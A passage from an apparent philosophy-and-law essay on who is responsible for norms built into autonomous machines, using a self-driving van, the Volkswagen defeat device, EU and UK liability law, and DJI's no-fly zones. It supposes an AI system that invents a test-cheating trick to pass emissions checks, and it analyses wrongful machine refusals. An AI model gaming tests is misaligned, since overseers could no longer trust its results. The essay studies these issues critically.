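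### One setting for everyone

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue against letting each user choose. They compare personal settings to a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if all had cooperated. The invented figures below show one person's yearly risk of dying on the road, in chances per million.

| Her setting | Everyone else impartial | Everyone else selfish |
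|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 4 | 6 |
| Selfish | 3 | 5 |

The selfish setting lowers her own risk by 1 in either column, so she has a reason to choose it. But everyone else has the same reason, and if everyone chooses it, her risk is 5, compared with 4 if nobody does. A mandatory impartial setting would therefore serve even selfish people better than a free choice. An agreement between manufacturers might achieve the same result, but Gogoll and Müller doubt that companies around the world could reach one, particularly if their customers wanted something else.

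The main objection to requiring an impartial setting is that people may refuse to buy cars that have it. Contissa and colleagues cite surveys from 2015 in which most people approved of cars that minimise deaths but wanted to ride in one that protected its passengers. Most also seemed to disapprove of making the impartial setting compulsory. If self-driving cars are safer overall, a rule that keeps people in ordinary cars could cause more deaths than it prevents.

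The argument also covers fewer norms than it might seem to. It depends on everyone being sometimes a passenger and sometimes a pedestrian, so that each person gains from other people's restraint. This is true of speeding but not of the shrine, because a driver from another town gains nothing when other vans stay away from it. A mandatory rule about the shrine needs some other justification, such as respect for the residents.

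*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that autonomous cars should have no ethics setting, whether personal or mandatory. This may be attractive for rare crashes, since it spares everyone from deciding in advance whom to kill. But the car will still do something in an emergency, and even a rule that it always brakes in a straight line is somebody's choice. The proposal cannot apply to everyday norms such as how fast to drive, because a van has to travel at some speed.

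### Public decision

Someone has to have the authority to impose a mandatory setting. Deciding publicly what a machine must or must not refuse is different from applying existing law to it. The best argument for a public decision is that it gives a voice to people who are neither users nor customers, such as pedestrians and the residents near the shrine.

In 2017 a German government ethics commission proposed that self-driving cars should put human life before animal life and should never choose between people based on personal features such as age. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, says the commission's report helped lead to Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021, which adopted the ban on weighing personal features.

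That ban conflicts with the preference for sparing the young, one of the strongest in the Moral Machine survey. Awad and colleagues warn of a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children, though they do not conclude that governments should follow the survey. A public decision can therefore be legitimate even if most people would choose differently when asked about a single crash.

A federal safety standard led manufacturers to fit most new American cars of the 1974 model year with the device Latour imagined, which stops a car from starting until the driver has fastened the seat belt. No state then required adults to wear a belt, so the machine enforced a norm that the law did not impose. Owners complained, partly because a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could keep the car from starting, and in October 1974 Congress responded by barring the regulator from requiring the device.

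Congress had given the regulator its authority and could limit it. Limiting it probably led to some deaths, but it also shows an advantage of public decisions over private ones. The angry drivers could complain to their representatives, while the owner of a van whose manufacturer invented the rule can complain only to the manufacturer.

In 2026, legislators in several US states proposed requiring 3D printers to block the printing of gun parts. Under such a law, an elected body would decide that the machine must refuse, whatever its manufacturer or owner thinks. Deciding which shapes to block would be hard, because a trigger guard can look much like a cupboard handle and a determined user can print a part in two halves. Unless the state supplies its own list of forbidden designs, the manufacturer will have to write one and decide how many harmless objects it is willing to block by mistake.

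Public bodies are slow, and a majority may care little about a small group's shrine, but these bodies can sometimes avoid the problem of built-in norms. Dignum describes systems whose surroundings make violations impossible, so the machine has no moral decision to make. If the council installed bollards that rose at dusk, the van would need no rule about the zone. The council would then be responsible for keeping vehicles out, including an ambulance that needed to get in.

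### What the manufacturer still decides

No single answer suits every norm in the van, because the norms protect different people.

| Norm | Who has the best claim to set it | What the manufacturer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | A public body, since pedestrians bear much of the risk | What to do in emergencies the law does not mention |
| Closed zone | The residents, through their council | Whether to enforce a custom that is not law |
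| Crates of animals | Disputed, since animals can neither buy vans nor vote | Whether to refuse loads that the law allows |
| Risk to the passenger herself | The user | How far the setting can go |

The manufacturer is therefore seldom the only designer of a machine's norms, but it usually decides which norms other people can change, and it fills in whatever they leave open. If a public authority required every van to keep to the posted limit without exception, that authority designed the rule that held the van to 60 on the night of the hospital trip. If the law only set the limit, the manufacturer chose to make the van unable to exceed it, even in an emergency.

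## When responsibility for use passes to the designer

Suppose the manufacturer wrote all the van's norms without sharing the decision with a public authority or courier firm. According to step 4 of the argument for the designer's responsibility, whoever fixes which ends a machine will serve is responsible for its use. The conclusion, step 6, is that designers are responsible. That seems right about the slow drive to hospital and wrong about a load of stolen televisions, although both are uses of the van. Whether it is right depends on what "responsible" means and on what someone must have known and been able to do before we can blame them.

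### Four kinds of responsibility

*Causal* responsibility belongs to anything that helped bring about an outcome. If the husband dies because he arrived late, the speed rule, his blocked artery and the distance to the hospital are all causes. Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *AI, agency and responsibility*, give the example of an alarm clock, which causes someone to notice that it is time to go but earns no moral praise for it.

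*Role* responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. The manufacturer's safety engineer has to test the brakes, and the owner, as deployer, has to look after the tyres. People have these duties before anything goes wrong, and can neglect them without harming anyone.

Someone is *morally* responsible for something if it is appropriate to blame or praise them for it. They are *legally* responsible if a court can punish them or make them pay for it, and a company can be legally responsible even if it did nothing wrong.

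If Step 4 is about causal responsibility, it is true but trivial, since the people who built the road also helped to cause the trip. If it is about legal responsibility, its truth depends on what legislators decide. The interesting claim is about moral responsibility. Role responsibility still matters to that claim, because people who mean no harm can deserve blame, commonly for neglecting a duty.

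### Control, knowledge and freedom

Philosophers' lists of the conditions for blame differ slightly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names freedom to act, knowledge and causality. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, write that standard theories require most of causality, intentionality, control and knowledge. Besides having helped to cause the outcome, a person usually needs three things:

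- control, meaning that she could have made a difference to the outcome;
- knowledge, meaning that she knew, or should have known, what was likely to happen and why it mattered;
- freedom, meaning that nobody forced her.

Under the "should have known" standard, a designer cannot escape blame by never asking what happens when a passenger falls ill. Aristotle similarly held that a drunk man is responsible for the wrongs he does in ignorance, because he made himself ignorant.

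On the night of the hospital trip, the owner knows what is at stake and nobody is threatening her, but she cannot control the van's speed, so we cannot blame her for the slow drive. The manufacturer had that control when it wrote the rule, and it was free to write a different one.

An individual engineer may be in a weaker position than the company. According to the encyclopedia entry, managers and markets restrict what engineers can do, consequences are hard to predict, and a long chain of research and development obscures who caused what. The entry also cites Michael Davis's reply that engineers can and do take responsibility despite these difficulties. *Self-Driving Cars* (Borenstein, Herkert and Miller, 2017) distinguishes designers, who influence the direction of a design, from coders, who mostly implement what designers specify. A coder ordered to implement the speed rule has less freedom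 than the manager who chose it, and may know less about its purpose.

### What the maker of a hammer lacks

A company that sells a million hammers can be fairly sure that somebody will eventually attack someone with one. Foresight alone therefore cannot explain why we might hold the van's manufacturer responsible and not the hammer's. The difference is that the hammer's manufacturer can prevent the attack only by no longer selling hammers, because it cannot make one that drives nails but is harmless to people. The van's manufacturer can write a rule that takes effect in the situation it foresees, years after the sale, without restricting the van's other uses.

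A built-in norm also helps the designer foresee how the machine will behave. The maker of an ordinary van can only guess how many owners will obey a speed limit. The designer of the speed rule knows that whenever anyone orders the van to do 90 on a road with a limit of 60, a working van will do 60. He does not know who will give the order or why, but he can estimate how often the rule will change what the van does.

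For example, suppose there are 100,000 such vans, and each year 1 in 1,000 makes an urgent hospital trip for which no faster vehicle is available, for a total of 100 trips. If the slower drive cuts each patient's chance of survival from 80% to 70%, as in the earlier example, about 10 more patients will die each year. The manufacturer cannot predict which patients will die, but it can foresee the deaths better than the owners can, since most owners will never make such a trip. The rule's designer therefore cannot call the deaths unforeseeable, though the rule may still be justified because it saves more than 10 pedestrians a year.

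This advantage is limited to situations the norms cover. The manufacturer knows that some of its vans will carry stolen goods, but none of its rules covers stolen goods, so for those trips it is in much the same position as the maker of hammers.

### Second-order responsibility

The philosophers Illies and Meijers offer an account that can treat the two trips differently. They define an *action scheme* as the repertoire of possible actions open to a person or group in a given situation, each of them attractive to some degree. It resembles an option set that also includes how appealing each option is. Physical, social and intentional circumstances shape it. On the hospital night, these include the van's engine, the law on speeding and the owner's fear for her husband.

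A new artefact can change an action scheme by altering an option's appeal or by removing the option. A speed bump makes fast driving less attractive but still possible, while the van's rule removes that option. Illies and Meijers describe similar choices for saving electricity. Education could make people more willing to turn off the lights, and a law could make it costly to leave them on. A smart bulb that goes out whenever the room is empty would remove the option of leaving it on.

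On their account, the user remains responsible for what she does. The designer has *second-order responsibility*, meaning responsibility for changing what other people are able or likely to do. A thief who drives off with the televisions is therefore responsible for the theft, and the manufacturer is responsible for having supplied a van that could carry them. The manufacturer's responsibility is small because any van could have carried them. It is much larger on the hospital night, because the manufacturer removed the option that mattered most.

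Illies and Meijers write that if we coerce someone into doing something, we are responsible for the action and she is not. The van does not quite coerce its owner, since she can still get out and call an ambulance. But she has no control over its speed while it is driving, so she is not responsible for that part of the trip.

They also reply to Peterson and Spahn, who deny that sets of options can be right or wrong. A driver whose brakes have failed and who can only choose whom to kill is in a morally worse situation than a driver who also has a third option in which nobody dies. This is convincing, and it explains how we can criticise the lack of an emergency exception even though the owner did nothing wrong.

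In *Action Schemes*, Selinger, Aguilar and Whyte (2011) argue that the original 2009 version of the account is internally inconsistent, and they suggest repairs. Illies and Meijers reply that these critics treat attractiveness as a feeling and action schemes as real things that can motivate people. In their view, an action scheme is only a conceptual tool, and people's beliefs and desires motivate them. They add that the appeal of going by car includes its cost and speed as well as how the driver feels about it.

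This means that attractiveness depends partly on the machine and partly on the person. Designers have much more control over the machine. They can be certain they have removed an option but can only guess how much more tempting they have made another, so their second-order responsibility is clearest for refusals.

In a related definition from 1998, quoted by Illies and Meijers, the Dutch philosopher of technology Jeroen van den Hoven gives the user of a system a *meta-task responsibility*. Besides doing her task, she must ensure that conditions allow her to do it, and to do it without causing harm. The idea also suits designers, who set many of those conditions. The van's owner can act responsibly in an emergency only if she learned beforehand that the van would not speed, is told at once that it is limiting her speed, and can quickly find another way to get help. A designer who leaves her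 uninformed has failed in this duty even if the speed rule is justified.

Illies and Meijers consider their notion broader because it covers the whole repertoire of actions, not only the conditions for a particular task. For example, a "fastest possible" setting may tempt a user not to drive carefully, even though she is still able to.

### The Volkswagen emissions software

In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) discovered that Volkswagen diesel cars contained a *defeat device*, which Johnson and Verdicchio describe as software that used sensors to detect when somebody was testing the car. It turned the emission controls on during the test so that the car met the legal limit, and off during ordinary driving, when emissions rose to as much as 40 times that limit.

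Johnson and Verdicchio analyse the fraud as *triadic agency*, in which a user delegates a goal, a designer makes an artefact to achieve it, and the artefact helps to bring the result about. By "user" they mean whoever commissioned the artefact, in this case Volkswagen's top management. The engineers were the designers.

Management claimed that the engineers had acted alone, reportedly because the engineers were afraid to admit that the engines would fail the test without expensive changes. Johnson and Verdicchio point out that, even if so, managers had deliberately set the goals and created a culture in which engineers feared failure. All three parts of the triad contributed to the fraud, but only the people in the triad can be responsible for it.

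The analysis mostly leaves out the people who bought the cars. They drove freely and caused illegal pollution whenever they drove, but they had no reasonable way to know they were causing it. The designers had deprived them of the knowledge they needed to be blameworthy. On the hospital night, the van's designer deprives its owner of control. In both cases, the designer is responsible for part of the use because he meets a condition for responsibility that he has prevented the user from meeting.

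Johnson and Verdicchio also imagine that Volkswagen replaces its engineers with an AI system and tells it to pass the test without making the car more expensive. The system invents the same trick. They presented this case as futuristic, though software that writes software is now ordinary. They would look for responsibility among the managers and the people who built the system, who might be negligent if they asked for results without caring whether the method was legal, or never asked whether legal limits would apply.

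They restrict responsibility to people because they see responsibility as a way to motivate people to prevent harm. Someone who thinks blame is about what people deserve would want another reason for the restriction, but could hardly object to blaming managers who set a goal and ignored how the system might reach it.

### Five cases

The table shows who meets the conditions of blame when something goes wrong with the van.

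| What happens | Manufacturer | User or deployer |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty map update lets the son drive at 90 through a village, and he injures a pedestrian | Control and freedom; knowledge if reasonable tests would have revealed the fault | The son meets all three |
| The software mistakes the sick husband for an animal and refuses to move, and he dies | Control and freedom; knowledge if the mistake was foreseeable | The owner has knowledge and freedom but no control |
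| A thief uses the van to carry stolen televisions | Freedom; only general knowledge and little control | The thief meets all three |
| The son tricks the speed rule and injures a cyclist | Freedom; control and knowledge depend on how easy the trick was | The son meets all three |
| A courier firm raises the van's top speed, and it injures a cyclist | Freedom, and control and knowledge of which settings it left open | The firm meets all three; the firm's employee may lack knowledge and freedom |

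When the van permits something its designer built it to refuse, the user normally remains responsible. The son wanted to do 90 and knew the risk, so the manufacturer's mistake does not excuse him. But if he had shouted "ninety" as a joke, certain from long experience that the van would refuse, he would have been careless at most, and more of the blame would fall on the manufacturer, whose promise had made the order seem harmless. Where a norm requires judgment, as the crate rule does, even a carefully designed machine will allow some bad requests, so a single failure does not show that the designer was at fault.

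The owner is least responsible in the case of the wrongful refusal. She laid her husband on the floor of the cargo area because he could not sit up, and she did everything else she could. Whether the manufacturer is to blame depends on how it tested the camera. If it used only crates and empty floors, it should have realized that it did not know how the software would classify a person lying down. The manufacturer has even less of an excuse on the original hospital night, because the van worked as designed. The manufacturer chose to hold the van to 60, and it could foresee that some passengers would be ill.

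The norms never covered the theft of the televisions, and it would be strange if a rule about small crates made the manufacturer responsible for burglary. The manufacturer could become responsible if the police told it that a gang was using a particular van. It would then have specific knowledge, and if it could disable the van remotely, it would also have control.

Defeating a constraint makes the user's guilt clearer, because it takes deliberate effort. Suppose the son fits a device that reports a false position, so that the software applies a motorway limit in the village. The designer's responsibility depends on whether he could have anticipated this. Borenstein and colleagues note that foreseeable use is not the same as intended use. They also ask how open companies will be about what a self-driving car is designed to do when users get around its safety features, as when a parent puts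 a child in it alone. If the device takes weeks to build in a workshop, the designer bears little responsibility. If a fridge magnet could fool the sensor and the designer knew it, he was negligent. He was also negligent if he included an emergency exception that anyone can use just by claiming to be ill.

If the courier firm changed a setting that the manufacturer had left open, the firm is responsible for the change as the designer of that norm. The manufacturer is still responsible for offering the setting, particularly if the setting allowed a top speed well above the legal limit. The employee in the van may not know about the change, and may fear for her job if she complains. If the firm had instead broken into a locked setting, its position would resemble the son's.

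These cases do not support step 4 as it stands. Deciding which ends a machine will serve does not make a designer responsible for everything people do with it. The cases better support a narrower premise, that whoever sets a norm is responsible for what it stops people from doing and for failures of the norm that they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. Step 6 must then be narrower too, because designers would be responsible only for those parts of the machine's use.

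### Responsibility is not a fixed sum

A designer can have more responsibility without the user having less, though the word "passes" in this section's title suggests otherwise. *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action* (Blomberg, 2023) uses a case to show why. Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He truthfully tells Omar that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, expecting Omar to take revenge. Omar freely decides to kill Mouzone, and does so.

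Blomberg argues that Stringer is as much to blame for the killing as if he had fired the gun himself. Omar is presumably fully to blame as well. "Fully" here means without excuse and in proportion to the badness that a person intended and foresaw, so more than one person can be fully to blame for the same killing. Other philosophers hold that Stringer can answer only for what he told Omar, because Omar freely decided to kill. Even on their view, blaming Stringer for his words does not reduce Omar's blame for the shot.

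A designer seldom intends the harm, so he is rarely in Stringer's position. Blomberg thinks someone who recklessly or negligently brings about another person's wrongdoing can be partly, but not fully, to blame for it. That fits the faulty map update, where the son may be fully to blame for the injury and the manufacturer partly to blame.

Compensation, unlike moral responsibility, is a fixed sum. If the injured pedestrian is owed €100,000, whatever the manufacturer pays reduces what the son has to pay. People who treat moral responsibility the same way may be thinking of compensation.

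Still, a designer's action sometimes reduces the user's responsibility. The Volkswagen drivers, for example, escape blame because they didn't know what the engineers had done, not because the engineers were to blame.

### Many hands

A van is the work of many people, each of whom may know and control only a little. Philosophers call this the *problem of many hands*, a term Dennis Thompson introduced in 1980 when discussing the responsibility of public officials. Suppose the mapping team assumes that the safety team has dealt with emergencies, and the safety team assumes that call centre staff can lift the speed limit, when in fact they can't. The company has then left patients without help, although nobody decided to do so or knew that it had happened.

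Borenstein and colleagues apply "The Rules", a set of principles drawn up by computing professionals, engineers and ethicists. Under one of them, each person is responsible for the effects that he or she could reasonably foresee, and involving more people does not reduce that responsibility. Another requires designers to make a reasonable effort to consider the wider system of people and machines in which their product will operate.

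Borenstein and colleagues contrast this approach with Richard De George's analysis of the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car with a dangerously placed fuel tank. De George thought that engineers should not generally have to challenge their managers, especially at the risk of their careers, and that regulators should be mainly responsible for correcting such problems. Borenstein and colleagues disagree, pointing out that the Pinto met the rear-collision standards of its time.

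The rule against dilution is right, but it does not fully solve the problem, because dividing up the work can leave each person unable to foresee the harm. In the van's case, the mapping team might have no reason to ask what the call centre can do, but the people who divided the work did, since coordinating the teams was their job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar proposal that organisations need both good individuals and a structure that encourages good conduct. A manufacturer could make one person answerable for every refusal that might endanger a life, but this would be fair only if that person also had the power to change the rules.

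### When machines learn

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that some machines were creating a responsibility gap. Because these machines learn after people build them, he wrote, in some cases "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. The machine cannot be responsible either. Oimann and Tollon describe how Robert Sparrow and Heather Roff extended this worry to autonomous weapons. If a weapon learns from experience, Sparrow argued, its programmers can neither predict nor control what it eventually does.

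The van's planner creates no such gap, because somebody wrote the speed rule and could predict what it would do. The voice assistant is more likely to create one. A woman in labour might scream that she is going to kill her husband if he doesn't get her to the hospital, and the assistant might take this as a threat of violence and refuse the trip. Nobody wrote a rule that excludes her, and the developers might never have imagined anyone saying this.

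Johannes Himmelreich replies that a commander who uses an autonomous weapon may have no control over a particular harm but still controls the risk of harm, because he decides whether to use the weapon. This reply also works well for the designer of the voice assistant, who chose to rely on a trained model instead of a written rule. He could have learned from tests roughly how often the model refuses acceptable requests. He could also predict that some passengers in trouble would say alarming things, even if he could not predict this woman's words.

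Other replies question what people want when they look for someone to blame. John Danaher thinks automation may produce a retribution gap, in which people want to punish somebody but find no suitable target. Steven Kraaijeveld answers that this desire is a poor guide to who deserves blame. Daniel Tigard argues that responsibility takes several forms, so people can demand an explanation from someone even when punishment would be inappropriate. Mark Coeckelbergh emphasises that people are responsible *to* others, including those a technology affects.

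Oimann and Tollon trace much of the disagreement to an older dispute. Some philosophers think a person must be responsible, by having capacities such as control, before others may hold her responsible. Others think the practice of holding people responsible makes them responsible. Oimann and Tollon found nobody in the second group who believes in the gap, which is understandable, since a practice can adapt to new machines.

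The gap is narrower than Matthias feared, whichever side of that dispute is right. It remains open for mistakes of a kind that no reasonable test would have revealed. In such a case there may be nobody to blame, though the manufacturer can still owe the woman an explanation and a repair. A second woman refused in the same way a month later would have a much stronger complaint, because the manufacturer would by then know about the problem.

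The manufacturer can also act on what it learns. According to the *Collingridge dilemma*, society has the most control over a technology early on, when it knows least about the effects, and loses control as it learns more. Remote updates reduce this loss of control, because a manufacturer can use them to correct every van it has already sold. It therefore has less excuse the longer it waits to make a correction.

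### Safeguards taken on and safeguards left out

A designer who installs a safeguard takes on a new duty, because people rely on safeguards. Borenstein and colleagues discuss a fatal crash in May 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry turning across its path. Tesla suggested that the system might not have detected the white trailer against a bright sky. A journalist they quote argued that the wider problem was drivers trusting Autopilot too much and no longer watching the road. Tesla then announced changes, including a limit on how long drivers could take their hands off the wheel.

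An owner whose van has braked automatically for every cyclist for three years may stop looking for them. If an update then disables this feature, cyclists are in more danger than if she had always driven an ordinary van. The designer encouraged her to rely on the system, so he must keep it working or make sure she knows that it has stopped.

This duty does not require perfection. A crate check that misses 5 bad loads in 100 may still be worth having, as long as the manufacturer does not present it as certain. One of The Rules forbids deceiving users about a machine or its foreseeable effects.

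Designers can also be responsible for safeguards they leave out, because the maker of a van that obeys every order has still decided what its users can do. If such duties came only from installing safeguards, a company could avoid them by installing none, and careful designers would bear all the blame. Leaving out a safeguard is a choice if the designer knew, or should have known, of the danger and could feasibly have added protection. It is a bad choice if the protection would have prevented much more harm than it caused, at a reasonable cost.

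By this standard, the maker of hammers does nothing wrong, because a hammer that cannot be used to crack a skull is not feasible. A van that would not carry stolen televisions might be feasible, but the manufacturer would have to inspect every load and check who owned it. The cost and the intrusion on honest customers are good reasons not to build one. A speed rule is much easier to add to a van that already has a map and a speedometer, so a manufacturer that omits it needs a better reason than cost. One such reason might be to let people hurry in an emergency.

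Omitting a norm also differs from omitting an exception to one. If the manufacturer leaves out the speed rule, the son can endanger the village, but only if he decides to. If it installs the rule without an exception for emergencies, the owner loses those minutes whatever she decides. The second omission is harder to excuse because the designer's choice leads to harm without any decision by the owner.

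## How law and public judgment assign responsibility

The law does not have to hold whoever sets a norm responsible for what the norm prevents and for the failures they could have foreseen. A court must decide who compensates an injured cyclist even when nobody deserves blame, and legislators want rules that are easy to apply. One simple rule would make users liable for what the machine did if they could have overruled it, and the manufacturer liable otherwise. European and British law follow this rule only in part.

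### Defective products in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, and the old rules still cover earlier ones. Member states had until 9 December to write it into national law. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), while Ireland had not published even a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

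Liability under the European Union's directive does not depend on fault. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect or that the law requires. Software counts as a product. The directive's preamble also mentions voice assistants and traffic data for navigation as services that can count as components, so the van's map, planner or assistant could make the van defective.

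Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A product remains within that control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, even if it never does. Suppose a village lowers its speed limit and the van's map still shows the old one. A manufacturer that could have updated the map may be liable for a resulting crash, whereas one that had no way to update the software after sale could argue that the van was safe when sold. Republican political theorists object to power over other people even when nobody uses it, and the directive can likewise make a manufacturer liable for a power to update that it never used. According to the preamble, however, the manufacturer is not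 liable for the lack of an update that it supplied but the owner failed to install.

The directive also narrows the responsibility gap, at least for compensation. The preamble says a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. If the voice assistant mistook the scream of a woman in labour for a threat and refused to drive her, she would not have to show that anyone was careless. But a manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that even the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence for certain kinds of product. It is unclear how courts will reconcile the two provisions when a model makes a mistake that surprises everyone.

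Dyrkolbotn and colleagues expected defects to be hard to prove when a machine uses its own judgment instead of following a fixed rule. The directive partly addresses this problem. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect is likely, and the court must then presume the defect exists unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Courts can also order a manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence, such as test results.

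Refusals fit the directive less well than crashes do, because the preamble ties defectiveness to a lack of safety, not to fitness for use. A van that will not start is useless but would not normally be called dangerous. If the husband died because the camera mistook him for an animal, the manufacturer could argue that a parked van is as safe as a van can be. His widow could reply that a lift whose doors stayed shut in a fire would be unsafe, even though it too would only be failing to do something. Her claim would be weaker if the van had only kept to 60, because she would have to persuade a court that the public is entitled to expect vans to speed in an emergency. A user who loses only money or time because of a refusal can claim nothing under the directive, which covers death, injury, and some damage to property and data.

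A manufacturer is also exempt if it proves that the defect was due to compliance with legal requirements. This defence would probably succeed if a statute required every van to keep to the speed limit. It would probably fail if the law merely forbade people to speed, because the manufacturer would then have chosen to enforce the limit itself. This is close to the distinction between norms designed by a public authority and those designed by a company. Under the philosophical argument, however, an authority that designs the norm is responsible for it, whereas in that case nobody is liable under the directive, which applies only to businesses such as manufacturers and importers. The widow would have to base any claim against the state on other national law.

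A user's fault can reduce the compensation a manufacturer owes only if the user is the one injured. Suppose a defect in the van and the son's recklessness together cause a crash, and a court values the injury at €100,000. If the victim is a cyclist, the manufacturer owes her the full amount, because another person's contribution does not reduce its liability. If the victim is the son, the court may reduce his compensation, perhaps to €40,000, or refuse it.

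The directive also prevents manufacturers from limiting their liability to an injured person by contract. This affects Slavkovik and colleagues' proposal that a user may override some refusals if she accepts liability. The owner might become liable to the cyclist as well by pressing "I accept", but she could not release the manufacturer from liability for a defect. A warning on the screen would not release the manufacturer either because, according to the preamble, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

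### The person in the driving seat

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a *user-in-charge* is someone sitting where she could control the vehicle while an authorised self-driving feature is driving it. She commits no offence arising from the way it drives. If the vehicle runs a red light, for example, she is not guilty of running it, even though she could have braked.

She can lose this protection after the vehicle issues a *transition demand*, which requires her to take control within a set period. Once that period ends, she is generally responsible for the driving again. She also remains responsible for unpaid tolls, and for where the vehicle is standing if she chooses to leave it. She loses her protection, too, if the feature is running somewhere it isn't authorised to run because she, or someone else with her knowledge, tampered with the equipment. If the van could legally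 drive itself only on motorways, the son would lose his protection in the village because he used a device to report a false position.

Under the UK Act, each authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, a company with general responsibility for keeping it able to travel safely and legally. The company does not replace the driver as the defendant in a speeding case, but the transport minister can vary, suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation if it commits a traffic infraction. This gives the company a strong reason to make the speed limit a hard constraint, although the Act requires only an "acceptably low risk" of infractions.

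This arrangement broadly matches the view that responsibility depends on control and knowledge, but it could excuse someone who has both. The son is plainly to blame if a faulty map lets the van obey his order to drive at 90 through the village. The Act protects him only if he was not controlling the vehicle, and it defines control as control of the vehicle's motion. If a spoken order counts as control, he is guilty like any other driver. Otherwise, he may escape conviction for dangerous driving, because none of the listed exceptions covers a user who asks for the offence.

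A vehicle may also travel with nobody ready to take over. Mondaq's *Driverless Trucks And Vans* explains that a licensed operator must oversee such journeys and is responsible for running the service, while the authorised entity is responsible for the technology. If mud covers a delivery van's sensor, for example, an investigator would ask who let the van leave the depot. The operator must also detect and respond to problems during a journey. If a passenger's heart attack counts as such a problem, the owner in the hospital example would have someone to report it to.

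Most of these rules are not yet in force. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. The minister cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles, and that statement was still a draft in October 2026, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*. The same month, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed bringing software under Britain's product liability rules. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) expects no final report until late 2027.

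### A speed rule that yields

The European Union already requires a version of the van's speed rule. Intelligent speed assistance uses feedback, such as a warning or a push back from the accelerator, to get speeding drivers to slow down. New types of car, van, lorry and bus have needed it since 6 July 2022 and all new vehicles since 7 July 2024, according to the Council of the European Union (2021).

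Drivers can override Intelligent Speed Assistance. The European Commission describes a driver who uses it as "always in full control" of her speed. Some systems cut engine power at the limit, but the driver can go faster by pressing the accelerator harder. *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*, by the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, states that she must also be able to switch the system off for the rest of the journey. In a van with such a system, the owner could have driven her husband to hospital at 90, and she would have been answerable under ordinary speeding law.

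The ETSC wanted drivers to need more steps to switch the system off than to override it, so that they would notice the difference. An override is enough for a single emergency, but drivers can also use the off switch because they are tired of the feedback.

European Union (2023) rules require manufacturers to report the share of driving time or distance that people spend with the system on, and the share they spend overriding the speed limit it detects. A designer deciding whether to allow an override needs these figures, because an override saves lives only if people don't use it too much more often for joyrides than for emergencies. The reports show how often people override the system but not why, so they don't distinguish someone driving to a hospital from someone late for work.

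### Whether liability follows the power to override

| Situation | Who could step in | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| EU speed assistance is on | The driver | The driver, if she speeds |
| A British van drives itself, with a user-in-charge | The user-in-charge | The authorised company, to the regulator |
| The same van, after a transition demand has run out | The user-in-charge | The user-in-charge, in most cases |
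| A defective product in the EU that its manufacturer can update | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, in compensation |

The second row is the exception to the simple rule. A user-in-charge can take the wheel at any moment, but she does not answer for the van's driving until it issues a transition demand, the signal for her to take over. Under the Act, a vehicle counts as travelling autonomously only if nobody is watching the road, ready to intervene at once. Someone who has stopped watching, as the law allows, can take over in principle but doesn't know when she should. In philosophers' terms, she has some control but lacks knowledge. The transition demand gives her that knowledge and makes her liable for the driving.

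A manufacturer, by contrast, has staff, accident reports and time to think, so it can reasonably be expected to update its products without a prompt. The law thus seems to hold those with the power to override a machine responsible only when they can reasonably be expected to use that power. Whether a person was in that position is a question of fact. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) predicts that British liability investigations will depend on whether the system or a human was in control at the time, and that insurers will need the vehicle's data to find out.

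If an override always moved liability to the user, manufacturers would also have a bad incentive. A company could protect itself by adding an override to every norm, including norms that no user should be able to break.

### DJI withdraws its no-fly zones

DJI, a Chinese company and the world's largest drone maker, once built a hard constraint into its products and later removed it. It voluntarily began blocking flights in restricted airspace in 2013, according to IDGA's *DJI Removes Key Flight Restriction Solution in US*. According to Fortune (2015), the drone compared its GPS position with a map of no-fly zones and would not fly into them. DJI knew that some customers had good reasons to fly there, so it let users with verified accounts unlock some zones themselves.

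On 13 January 2025, DJI turned its no-fly zones in the United States into "enhanced warning zones". According to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*, the app still warns pilots who approach an airport, a nuclear power plant or a wildfire, but no longer stops them.

DJI said that removing its no-fly zones put control "back in the hands of the drone operators", in line with regulators' principle that the operator bears final responsibility. PetaPixel's *DJI Gets Rid of No-Fly Zones, Users Expected to Fly Safely* (2025) reports two further reasons. American and European aviation authorities had by then drawn up their own zones, and DJI's head of global policy, Adam Welsh, said similar changes the company made in Europe a year earlier had shown "no evidence of increased risk". That is the company's own assessment, and a year may be too short to show a change in the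 rate of rare accidents.

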